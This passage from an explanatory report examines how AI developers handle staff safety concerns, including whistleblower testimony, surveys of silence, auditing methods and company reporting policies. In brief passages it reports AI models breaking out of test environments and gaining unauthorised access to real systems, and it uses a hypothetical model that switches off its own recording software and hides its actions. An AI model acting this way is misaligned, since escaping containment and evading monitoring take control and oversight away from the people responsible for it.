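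Some coverage called Coxon a whistleblower and the posts alarmed members of Congress, but the testimony that followed was to the New York City Council. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him after urging AI whistleblowers to come forward. He told the council that AI companies move fast and fix things later, and that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI if they continue. Stan also reports his more specific allegation that the companies leave most of their programming to AI and that employees have become lax about reviewing the results. Anthropic or an outside auditor could test that claim by planting errors in the code and seeing whether staff catch them.

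Coxon complained about recklessness and competition. He said the people building AI believed it was dangerous and carried on. He did not complain about bosses who shouted or punished people for reporting problems.

Several current employees agreed with him publicly. Evan Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, and Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". They would probably not have posted these opinions under their own names if they had expected to be fired for them. But AI companies have sometimes warned of the same danger, so Hubinger and Marks were not contradicting their employer's public position. It would be better evidence of open dissent if an employee could say that a particular model was unfit for release and remain in good standing.

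Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press when Coxon resigned. It sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, to the New York hearing. The companies' representatives stressed their focus on safety there, according to the Associated Press report *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Izaguirre's longer version of the report (2026) adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed within days of the resignation that AI development needed to slow down, as had Altman and Musk.

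On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to PBS News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Coxon's warning may have contributed, but Anthropic had other reasons for caution. That summer its models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

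Outsiders know little about what staff had noticed before those incidents. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to Amodei that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions and had not told him how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. If there were earlier cases, investigators could ask who saw them and whether those people reported them. The answers would reveal more about safety reporting at Anthropic than Coxon's testimony does.

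### Silence and being overruled

To show that leaders overruled a concern, an investigator needs a dated message that someone with authority received and a later decision that went against it. Turner's proposal fits this description if his account is right. The warnings at X fit it less well, because the managers who received them may not have controlled Grok. Coxon's general warning contained little that Anthropic's leaders did not already know.

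Executives can be right to overrule a concern, because some objections are wrong and a developer that delayed a release whenever somebody objected would never release anything. An executive who rejects a warning after reading the evidence and writing down the reasons has done the job properly, even if the decision turns out badly. Journalists can seldom tell whether an executive did this or neglected the job by rejecting the warning unread, because companies rarely publish their reasons.

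Silence can also make a concern easier to overrule. Suppose ten researchers think a model is unsafe, but nine are afraid to say so. The executive hears from one person and may reasonably conclude that the other nine disagree. The records then suggest that the concern was considered and rejected on its merits, though the executive might have decided differently after hearing from all ten. Fear may therefore have contributed to a decision even when the decision-maker was clearly warned.

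Staff who see their colleagues overruled may also stop speaking up. A tester who has seen leaders act on three of the last ten safety concerns might put the chance of changing a decision at 0.3. With the starting values of the earlier inequality, the tester speaks up. If leaders overrule the next five concerns, they have acted on three of fifteen, and the tester's estimate falls to 0.2. The expected benefit of speaking up then no longer exceeds the expected penalty, so the tester keeps quiet even though no leader has become harsher.

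### Which concerns become public

Cases in which leaders overruled a concern dominate the public record partly because they are easier to discover. An employee whose warning failed has e-mails to show a reporter and a reason to be angry. Someone who never sent the warning has no e-mails, and may be ashamed of having kept quiet. In this invented example, staff withhold four hazards for every one that leaders hear about and overrule:

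| What happened to the hazard | Number | Chance that the press learns of it | Expected press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff withheld it | 80 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Leaders overruled it | 20 | 20% | 4 |

If staff withheld four concerns for every one that leaders overruled, but newspapers reported five overruled concerns for every withheld one, readers would wrongly think silence was the smaller problem. The episodes at these companies therefore prove that leaders sometimes overrule staff, but not that they do so more often than staff stay silent.

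AIWI's collection has the same limitation. AIWI reports that all six of its named whistleblowers tried internal channels first, but it selected its cases from more than 70 that were already known. Those cases could not include people who told neither their manager nor a journalist.

A company may have few leaks because its managers handle concerns well, because its staff fear being traced, or because reporters have fewer contacts there, so a shortage of leaks does not show that the company is healthy. None of the sixteen anonymous disclosures that AIWI profiles comes from Google, yet Google's disputes with Gebru and Turner were among the most public in the industry.

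## How the flow of safety concerns can be measured

Newspapers mostly learn of concerns that staff raised and leaders rejected. To find out how many concerns staff kept to themselves, researchers have to ask them or compare what they report with hazards known from other sources. Both methods are difficult, and almost all the published figures on AI staff come from asking staff directly.

### Surveys of AI staff

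The most quoted figure comes from a survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency, a commercial agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity.

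The article's headline says that 82% stay quiet "on safety", but the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. A worker who said nothing about an exaggerated sales slide therefore counts the same as one who said nothing after seeing a model hide its actions. The question as reported also has no time limit, so it counts someone who stayed quiet once in a ten-year career.

The 82% also depends on who chose to answer. Suppose 60% of AI workers have stayed silent at least once, and that they are three times as likely as their colleagues to fill in a survey about staying silent. The survey would then receive 180 answers from people who had stayed silent for every 40 from people who had always spoken up, which gives 82%. Ruling this out would require knowing how the agency found its respondents and how many people ignored the invitation. "AI workers" could also include staff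 of firms that only build products on other companies' models, so the figure cannot be assumed to hold for the few developers that train the most advanced models.

The survey answers support only the claim that some people who work on AI withhold concerns and attribute this to the risk to their careers. They do not show that harsh leaders are the cause, since fear of being blacklisted or losing shares can silence someone whose own manager is kind.

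Software can now fill in online surveys too. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) examines, among others, a survey about safe spaces in computing education. One of its main themes was psychological safety, meaning that students could ask questions and make mistakes without embarrassment. The researchers suspect that AI-written answers, which tend to repeat textbook definitions, made this theme look more prominent than it was. Someone who used a chatbot to pose as an employee of an AI company would probably also submit a familiar story, that of an employee afraid to speak up.

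AIWI, the organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take part. The core survey takes five minutes, and an extended one takes ten more. It covers what staff worry about, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels exist. AIWI says it will publish a report but will not rank companies, which gives respondents less reason to flatter or punish their employer.

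To keep out impostors, AIWI asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, looks at how people arrived at the survey, and removes contradictory data. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but says on the same web page that its team monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The less a survey records about its respondents, the harder it is to show that they work where they say they do. Respondents also do not have to name their employer. If many leave it out, the results will describe the industry without showing whether companies, let alone individual leaders, differ.

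The organisation has also interviewed current and former staff of the leading developers. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system, and one expected that using it would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may be more distrustful than their colleagues. Still, the interviews revealed an obstacle that asking about fear would miss, because someone who doesn't know where to report a concern may not be afraid to report it.

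The wording of a survey invitation can bias the results. *research request prestige tax quantifying epistemic silence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks interns and junior researchers at AI safety organisations to take a four-minute survey on self-censorship. It first tells them that rank is the strongest predictor of silence, and that silence probably blocks information in their field. Readers who agree with these claims are more likely to take part, and everyone who takes part knows which answer the researcher expects.

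Even a short text can change how much silence people report when their bosses stay the same. *Disaffection at Work* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which some workers read an account of employment that emphasised justice and activism. They reported less fear-driven silence than other workers did, especially if their jobs were well protected, and were more open about cutting back their effort. A campaign group and a personnel department could therefore get different answers from the same employees.

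Randomizing some answers can protect survey respondents who fear being traced better than a privacy policy can. Statisticians have used this sort of method since the 1960s. In one version, each employee is asked whether they have withheld a safety concern and tosses a coin in private. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and answer honestly if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't show that the person withheld a concern. If 60% of 200 employees answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20% of staff have withheld a concern. This estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 if all 200 had answered a direct question honestly.

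### Sixteen anonymous disclosures

A different approach is to count the concerns that reach the press. AIWI selected 30 anonymous disclosures dating from March 2025 to February 2026 and classed 16 as AI safety concerns. It points out that this is more than the total number of named cases it had documented over nearly a decade.

Staff may have become more afraid to give their names, but leaks would have multiplied even if they had not, because AI companies have grown and reporters write about them far more than they did. The count is also of news stories rather than sources. One of the sixteen stories rests on a single source, while another draws on more than 30 current and former xAI workers.

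Some of the cases have little to do with staff who saw a hazard. One concerns slow progress on OpenAI's data centres. In another, a former Pentagon official questioned how xAI had won a contract. In a third, nearly 20 people described how a US government team allegedly used Grok to monitor federal employees.

In the case closest to safety reporting, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had cut testing time from months to days. Testers said that some dangerous capabilities had previously been discovered only two months into a test. AIWI's entry does not record whether the eight had first complained to their managers, so it cannot be used to judge the company's own channels.

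### Seven questions about a team

Inside a company, the usual starting point is the questionnaire from Edmondson's 1999 study. Team members rate seven statements from 1 to 7. In paraphrase, they are:

1. People on this team often hold mistakes against you.
2. Members can bring up problems and tough issues.
3. People sometimes reject others for being different.
4. It is safe to take a risk here.
5. It is hard to ask other members for help.
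6. Nobody here would deliberately undermine my efforts.
7. My colleagues value and use my particular skills.

Agreement with the first, third and fifth items lowers the team's score. Since psychological safety is a shared belief, researchers should check that members' answers are broadly similar before averaging them. A team average of 4 means little if half the members answered 7 and the other half, who perhaps report to a different person, answered 1.

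The second statement overlaps with what a safety auditor wants to predict. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026), a research review, found that studies largely represent psychological safety through communication, such as speaking up and open dialogue, and it questions whether communication alone is enough. If a questionnaire treats speaking up as part of psychological safety, then psychologically safe teams speak up more by definition. An auditor can avoid this circularity by leaving out the second statement when testing whether the score predicts safety reports.

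All seven statements are about the team, so a team could score 6 out of 7 while everyone on it feared an executive higher up. A developer would have to ask separately about the team lead, the safety team and the executives who decide on releases.

The labels on a survey's rating scale can also affect the results. *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023) asked employees to rate their last meeting and found that most gave it four or five stars. When it replaced the stars with phrases from "Not Effective" to "Very Effective", the spread of answers changed significantly. Fewer than one in five people responded to either version. A company could therefore appear to become more or less open just by relabelling its scale, and with a similar response rate, its score would leave out most of the staff.

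High ratings can also coexist with a serious hazard that someone has kept quiet about. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of customer support, draws on older psychology to explain why. On a rating scale, people give an overall verdict, which depends a good deal on their mood at the time and on how the experience ended. When they answer an open question, they recall whatever was recent and vivid. A tester who has had a pleasant quarter may rate the team 6 out of 7 and then, when asked for an example of something they didn't raise, describe three odd runs. A survey of safety reporting therefore needs open questions, even though the answers are harder to add up.

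### Why the safer unit can look worse

A low number of reported problems does not necessarily mean a team is safe, because the number can also depend on how openly people talk about mistakes. In a study of drug errors in eight hospital units, published in 1996, Edmondson expected the units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. A research assistant who did not know the rates then observed the units, interviewed their staff and ranked them by how openly people talked about mistakes. This ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors.

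The most likely explanation is that nurses in the well-led units were more willing to tell others about errors. The nurse who was "never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" and the one who expected to be "put on trial" both worked in units from this study. But the study covered only eight units, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them, so it could not prove that the well-led units were safer.

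Invented figures for two testing units at an AI developer show how large the distortion can be.

| | Open unit | Fearful unit |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in a year | 40 | 100 |
| Share that staff report | 80% | 20% |
| Reports | 32 | 20 |
| Hazards that nobody reports | 8 | 80 |

The fearful unit has ten times as many hidden hazards as the open one, but an executive who saw only the reports would conclude that the open unit had 60% more problems. If a civil leader then took over the fearful unit and the share of hazards that staff report rose to 50%, reports would rise from 20 to 50, and the new leader would seem to have made things much worse. Any bonus that depends on a low number of reports therefore rewards leaders for frightening staff out of reporting hazards.

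An auditor can estimate the total number of hazards, including unreported ones, by searching for hazards independently and checking which ones staff had already reported. Suppose the auditor finds ten in each unit. In the open unit, staff had reported eight of the ten, which suggests that they report 80% of hazards. Since they reported 32 in all, the estimated total is 32 ÷ 0.8, or 40. In the fearful unit, staff had reported two of the ten and 20 hazards in all, so the estimated total is 20 ÷ 0.2, or 100. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

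Ten hazards are too few for a firm conclusion. Two matches out of ten are compatible with a true reporting rate from about 3% to 56%, so the total could be fewer than 40 hazards or several hundred. The method also assumes that staff and auditor do not tend to find the same hazards. If both mainly catch the obvious ones, too many will match, and the auditor will overestimate the share of hazards that staff report. This error is worst for subtle faults, which are the ones a developer most depends on its staff to report.

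### What the paperwork can show

Records of what happens to concerns are cheaper to collect than an independent search, and each has its own way of misleading.

The simplest measure is the number of reports per employee. Testers come across more hazards than recruiters do, so reports per hundred test runs would be a fairer measure for testing teams. Staff may also file trivial reports if managers reward reporting, so it helps to keep a separate count of reports that could delay a release.

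The share of reports that staff make anonymously has no single good value, because a low share could mean that people are happy to give their names or that they think the hotline can identify them. Changes in the share should be read alongside the raw numbers. If a company receives 90 named reports and 10 anonymous ones in a year, dismisses a well-known critic, and receives 30 named reports and 10 anonymous ones the next year, the anonymous share rises from 10% to 25%. The number of anonymous reports has stayed the same, while named reports have fallen by 60. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) recommend that a government programme for AI whistleblowers accept anonymous reports, based on 30 cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Everyone in those cases blew the whistle, so the cases cannot show how many silent colleagues would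 have reported if they had had an anonymous channel.

AI developers are well placed to measure how long a concern takes to get from first observation to a decision-maker, because test logs record when a model misbehaved. The average delay can make a company where people are afraid to raise concerns look good, because it leaves out concerns that never arrive. If six concerns out of ten arrive in two days and the other four never do, the average is still two days. It is better to report what share reached someone with authority within a set time, such as a week. A concern can also lose detail on the way. The invented tester's finding reached the executive in four days, but by then it had been cut to half a line. An auditor could show engineers from outside the company the tester's logs and the executive's summary, in random order and without saying which finding each belongs to, and ask them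 to rate how serious each sounds. A large difference between the ratings would show how much the message was softened as it was passed up.

A company should limit how far it traces the flow of safety concerns. If it used its systems to see which employees opened a log and then said nothing, staff who know about OpenAI's tool for finding leakers would be unlikely to take that as encouragement to speak up. It would do less damage to have an outsider follow up a small sample of findings by talking to the people involved.

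Companies like to publish the share of concerns they have answered, but sending every reporter an automatic thank-you can bring that share to 100%. A stricter measure would count only cases in which someone with authority made a decision and gave the reporter a reason. Google DeepMind's response to Turner's proposal on the Pentagon contract counts as an answer under the looser measure but, if Turner's account is right, not under the stricter one. The share of concerns that leaders accept would be a poor target, because some concerns are mistaken.

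### What happens to those who report

Retaliation should show up in the later careers of people who raised concerns. An auditor can compare their pay, performance ratings, projects and departures with those of colleagues who had similar jobs and records beforehand. Few people report anything serious in a given year, so a difference could easily be due to chance. If 20 people raise serious concerns and five (25%) leave within a year, their departure rate looks high next to perhaps 15% of comparable colleagues. But even if their true rate were also 15%, five or more of the 20 would leave about one time in six. The auditor would need several years of data or would have to look into each departure. Departures are also an imperfect measure of retaliation, because some people who raised concerns will have left for better offers, and others may have stayed but lost all their interesting work.

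Exit interviews reach people missed by surveys of current staff. They usually take place in someone's last week, when the person still wants a reference and may have shares at stake. An outsider who calls six months later is more likely to get frank answers. Useful questions would be whether the person noticed a hazard they didn't report, whether they told a manager about any hazards they did report, and whose reaction they worried about.

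Researchers can use these measures to study abrasive leadership only by comparing teams under different leaders. This is hard because teams are small. If two teams have eight members each, and members' scores on Edmondson's questionnaire typically fall about one point from their team's average, the two averages have to differ by roughly a full point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Teams with different leaders usually have different work and deadlines too. The most informative comparisons are of the same team before and after its leader changes, or of an employee before and after moving to another leader to do the same job.

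Frequent surveys would help to catch those moments. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) describes a planned experiment at a consulting firm with about 30,000 employees, which already surveys its project teams every week. The experiment would compare staff who have no extra channel with staff who answer surveys and staff who talk to an AI agent. It would also link what people raise to their later performance ratings, the sort of data needed to follow reporters' careers. At an AI developer, the same link could frighten people away from the survey unless somebody outside the company held the data. The firm only starts a survey once a project has at least three people, but in a team of three a manager could still guess who had complained.

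### Ratings of companies' promises

Outsiders who cannot see these records have rated what companies put in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, one of which is a culture of speaking up. Based on two sentences in xAI's framework, it gives the company 75% for this criterion, mainly because xAI promises to protect whistleblowers, including those who tell government agencies about an imminent threat to the public. On the paper's scale, 75% means that a company covers the subject in substantial detail and that its implementation "appears thorough".

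It is hard to reconcile with former employees' allegations about safety at xAI, but it doesn't contradict them, because the researchers were not measuring conduct. They warn that companies may fail to keep their commitments, and mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised in its framework to share. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that scored 90% for speaking up. SaferAI may have given G42 good advice and then scored it fairly, but an outside scorer would have been more convincing.

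The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, used other documents and ranked the companies in almost the opposite order. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) covers whistleblowing policies, and in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade each company's governance more broadly.

| Company | Speaking up, from the safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Whistleblowing policy, where single items score up to 10 (Future of Life Institute, 2025) | Governance and accountability grade (Future of Life Institute, 2026) |
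|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 4.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 25% | 4.8 | C |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | F |

OpenAI scores far below xAI in Stelling and colleagues' assessment but far above it in the institute's. Stelling and colleagues read OpenAI's framework, which mentions a whistleblower policy but contains no promise against retaliation, while the institute looked at the policy itself. Neither score shows what would happen to an employee at either company after filing a report.

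The 2026 grades take some account of conduct, since one indicator is each company's reporting culture and whistleblowing record. For example, the institute considers the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says the company has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Considering conduct is a better test than reading the policy alone, though it still depends on episodes that became public.

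Written policies are more useful when the question about them is narrow enough to check. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes a question about whether the people who handle whistleblowers' reports can investigate senior management without management's approval. An auditor can verify the answer by reading the rules and then looking for an investigation conducted under them. By the 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai had returned the institute's questionnaire, but xAI had not.

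### Measures that check one another

A developer does not need all of these measures. Four would cover most of the ground, provided that an outsider collects the data and the leaders under examination see only totals:

- **Planted faults.** A few times a year, the auditor puts a known fault into test material and sees whether a report of it reaches someone who can stop a release.
- **A traced sample.** The auditor follows perhaps 20 real concerns from the first note to the decision, and records the delay, the change in wording and the reason given.
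- **A short anonymous survey.** Staff say whether they noticed a possible danger in the past three months, whether they told anyone who could act, and if not, why not.
- **Follow-up of reporters and leavers.** The auditor compares reporters' careers with those of similar colleagues and calls people six months after they leave.

The survey question has two parts because the share of staff who kept quiet means little without the number who had a concern. If 50 of 200 employees noticed a danger and 20 of them kept quiet, then 10% of all staff withheld a concern, but the rate among those who had one was 40%. Movchan's 82% cannot be broken down this way.

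A count of safety reports does not show how many hazards there were to report, whereas the number of deliberately planted faults is known. Using both measures can distinguish a change in the number of hazards from a change in how often people report them, which could affect the count in the same way.

| Number of real reports | Share of planted faults that staff report | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
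| Rising | Rising | Staff have become more open |
| Rising | Steady | There are more hazards, or staff are filing more trivial reports |
| Falling | Steady | There are fewer hazards |
| Falling | Falling | Staff are noticing less or withholding more |

The survey and the traced sample help with the last row. If staff say they noticed dangers but feared the consequences of reporting them, the leader's conduct is a plausible cause, and the auditor can check whether the problem is concentrated under one executive. If they say nobody ever acts on reports, the auditor can check that against the traced sample. If they noticed no dangers, the cause may be workload or distraction.

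Staff should know that the auditor plants faults, but not when. The auditor must be able to remove each fault before it affects a released model. Some faults must be serious enough to threaten a launch date, since people who readily report a broken test script may still hesitate to report a finding that would delay the executive's launch by a week. A developer that ran the four measures for a year before and a year after replacing a harsh executive would have better evidence on abrasive leadership and safety reporting than anyone has yet published about an AI company.

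## What companies can do: changing conduct, reporting channels and board oversight

If an audit shows that staff at an AI developer are withholding concerns, the company can try to change how its leaders behave, or it can create a reporting channel that bypasses those leaders. Hospitals and airlines have tried to change conduct for decades and have measured some of the results. Neither remedy works easily on a chief executive, because only the board has authority over that person.

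### Teaching people to behave differently

In *The Impact of Civility Interventions on Employee Social Behavior, Distress, and Attitudes* (2011), Leiter and colleagues tested a civility programme in Canadian hospitals. Staff in eight units met regularly for six months to discuss how they treated each other and practise treating each other better. Civility between colleagues and trust in management improved more in these units than in 33 comparison units, and staff reported less incivility from their supervisors. Absences also fell during the programme but were back to their old level a year later, while the gains in civility had lasted.

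The researchers did not assign units at random or count safety reports, and people who have spent six months talking about civility may rate it generously. The programme is designed for people who work side by side, so at an AI developer it might improve relations within the safety team without involving the executive who decides on releases.

*Defeating Abusive Supervision* (González-Morales and colleagues, 2018) tested training that taught supervisors to be more supportive. Subordinates of the trained supervisors later reported less abusive supervision than subordinates of untrained ones. This study is the closest match to the problem, but it too measured how staff rated their boss, not what they told the boss.

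Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee works on individual clinicians instead. When a co-worker or patient complains about a doctor, a trained colleague tells the doctor about it in a short private conversation, without deciding whether the complaint is true. If complaints accumulate, the colleague shows the doctor how their record compares with their peers'. A doctor who still does not change has to follow a plan set by a senior leader, and faces discipline if that fails. For most clinicians the process ends with the first conversation, which costs the hospital little and does not humiliate anyone.

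In *Using Coworker Observations to Promote Accountability* (2016), Webb and colleagues reported that only about 3% of Vanderbilt's medical staff had a pattern of complaints from co-workers. After a colleague showed them their record, 71% of them received no further complaints for a year. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway. If complaints arrive at random, a doctor who averages one a year has an 8% chance of receiving three or more in any given year and a 37% chance of receiving none the year after, even if nobody speaks to them. Co-workers may also stop complaining about a doctor once the doctor knows that someone has complained.

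Airlines train crew members to raise concerns and captains to listen to them. This training, called crew resource management, grew out of accidents like one in December 1978, when a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was working on a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed the point. Investigators recommended teaching captains to involve their crews in decisions and teaching crews to be more assertive.

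Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour, but the researchers could not tell whether flying had become safer. Crashes are so rare that an airline could train its crews for decades without seeing a difference in its own record. Helmreich and colleagues, who had helped to develop the training, acknowledged in 1999 that a small group of pilots rejected it. These may have been the most domineering captains, who most needed the training.

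Training only the junior person seems to achieve less. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 qualified anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them a reason to object. Those who had already attended the workshop objected no more than the others. Participants said they had held back because they doubted there was really a problem and because of the reaction they expected, and a workshop on wording removes neither obstacle. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) found that 40 trainees challenged senior doctors more after a coaching session, but the study had no comparison group, so the trainees may have improved simply by going through a second simulation.

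None of these studies examined founders or chief executives. Vanderbilt's approach works partly because a surgeon who ignores every conversation can eventually lose the right to operate there. Nobody can impose a similar penalty on a founder who controls the votes. An AI developer could still try the method on executives below that level. If it had 20 of them, it could start with ten chosen at random, then compare how many planted faults their teams and the other ten executives' teams report. A trial this small would detect only a large effect, but nobody has even that much evidence now.

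### What happens to a report at OpenAI

A company can set up a reporting channel without persuading anyone to behave better. OpenAI (2026) publishes its reporting rules in a Raising Concerns Policy, revised on 12 January 2026. The hypothetical tester who saw a model switch off its own recording software in three of forty runs is a useful test case.

1. **Who may report.** Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company may report, so the tester qualifies.
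2. **On what.** OpenAI separates misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or deliberate breaches of its AI rules, from AI safety concerns. The latter cover any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The tester does not need to show that anyone broke a rule.
3. **To whom.** OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. Staff can also go to the Compliance team at any time, or use an anonymous hotline that Compliance manages.
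4. **Who reviews it.** Compliance consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people have made the decision, or are making it, with enough information. If so, the review can end there. Otherwise Compliance can take the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee.
5. **What the reporter learns.** Compliance tells the tester when the review is over. OpenAI warns that not everyone will be fully satisfied with the result.

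OpenAI states that this review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. For reports of misconduct, the policy says the company will acknowledge the report within two business days, assign an investigator and give an update within 30 days. After some cases, including those involving retaliation or harassment, the company may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days later to check for reprisals. The policy sets no comparable timetable for safety concerns, although deadlines matter most for warnings such as one raised four days before a launch.

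The difference exists because an investigator can establish whether somebody forged an invoice, whereas reasonable people can disagree about whether three odd runs should delay a release. Asking whether the decision-makers had enough information is also a good test. In the invented case they did not, because the executive had seen half a line about a "minor logging anomaly". But Compliance would discover this only by comparing the tester's logs with the executive's summary. The safety team had already labelled the finding "rare, unconfirmed" and would probably repeat that label if asked.

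Harsh conduct fits awkwardly into these categories. Bullying counts as misconduct, but OpenAI excludes "purely interpersonal issues" that break no law or policy. Staff may therefore have no grounds to report an executive who frightens people without breaking a rule, even if that fear keeps them from raising safety concerns. Compliance could partly make up for this by reviewing conduct complaints and safety reports together. Several complaints about one executive's temper would deserve more attention if safety reports from that executive's teams had stopped at the same time.

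The broad definition of retaliation includes taking away responsibilities and deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without that exception, employers could never criticise the work of anyone who had made a report. Most disputes would arise over the exception, because a manager who wants to punish the tester can call the punishment feedback.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy has improved since the three-page version (OpenAI, 2024). AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment, counts eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations as at least partly met and calls the new policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI developer. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. According to AIWI, the policy still doesn't describe how staff can appeal or go straight to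 the board's safety committee, and it is unclear whether they could enforce its no-retaliation promise in court.

### The other developers

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second large AI developer to publish a whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI published its policy after a public row over its exit agreements, while Anthropic did so without a comparable scandal.

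Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding dangerous models, while an unpublished policy covers other wrongdoing. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the published policy is for employees and board members, and research partners also seem able to use it. Reports can be anonymous and go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic was also the first leading AI developer to promise to check compliance through monitoring and through internal and external reviews.

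Both recipients were co-founders of the company. A researcher who thought the founders as a group were cutting corners would have had little reason to report to them. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and told the Future of Life Institute that the new version has more reporting channels and lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route could help with small anomalies, because a tester can ask about one without accusing anybody.

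The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire allows a rough comparison of five developers. The answers for Google DeepMind and xAI come from the 2025 survey, because Google DeepMind reported no changes in 2026 and xAI did not reply that year.

| Developer | Is the policy public? | Covers safety concerns that break no rule? | Protects former employees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
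| Anthropic | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Only a summary | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Only a code of conduct | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No, only breaches of law | No answer |

OpenAI protects former employees only where European law requires it, a notable gap at a company that once used departing employees' shares to keep them quiet. xAI's survey answer has the largest practical consequence, because its policy would cover a tester who reported a model for hiding its actions only if the tester could identify a law that the behavior broke. xAI also named no specific forms of retaliation that it forbids.

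The developers' answers are self-reported, and some are too alike to be informative. All five chose the strongest available statement about independence, that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission. At OpenAI, an investigator who finds misconduct then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The investigator can therefore gather facts independently but does not decide the outcome alone. If the findings concern the chief executive, the only manager is the board.

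AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The scoreboard in its *AI Companies* lists only OpenAI's policy as public, but Anthropic has since published its own. Google DeepMind told AIWI that its policy is public and pointed to Google's code of conduct, which AIWI does not accept as enough. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have not published full policies either.

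No company on the scoreboard publishes the information AIWI considers more valuable: how many reports it receives, what it does about them and what happens to the people who made them. Asking for this would not be unusual, since AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Transformer reports that one AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

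### Lawyers who receive reports and defend the company

Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, reports went largely through the legal team. Company lawyers are an obvious choice because they know what counts as retaliation and can stop a manager from committing it. But they have a duty to the company and none to the person reporting.

If the tester tells a company lawyer about the three runs, loses their job a month later and sues, the same legal department helps to defend the company. The department already knows what evidence the tester has, and it may be able to keep its own notes out of court because conversations between a company and its lawyers are often confidential. That confidentiality belongs to the company, so the tester cannot waive it. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit also has a reason to write less down, but a safety reviewer needs a clear written record.

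The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, particularly those run by a legal department. OpenAI has reduced the conflict of interest by putting Compliance in charge, but AIWI finds it unclear how independent Compliance is of the company's lawyers and executives. OpenAI could go further by having Compliance report to independent directors and by paying for an outside lawyer chosen by the reporter. That lawyer would owe the reporter a duty that the company's own lawyers cannot owe.

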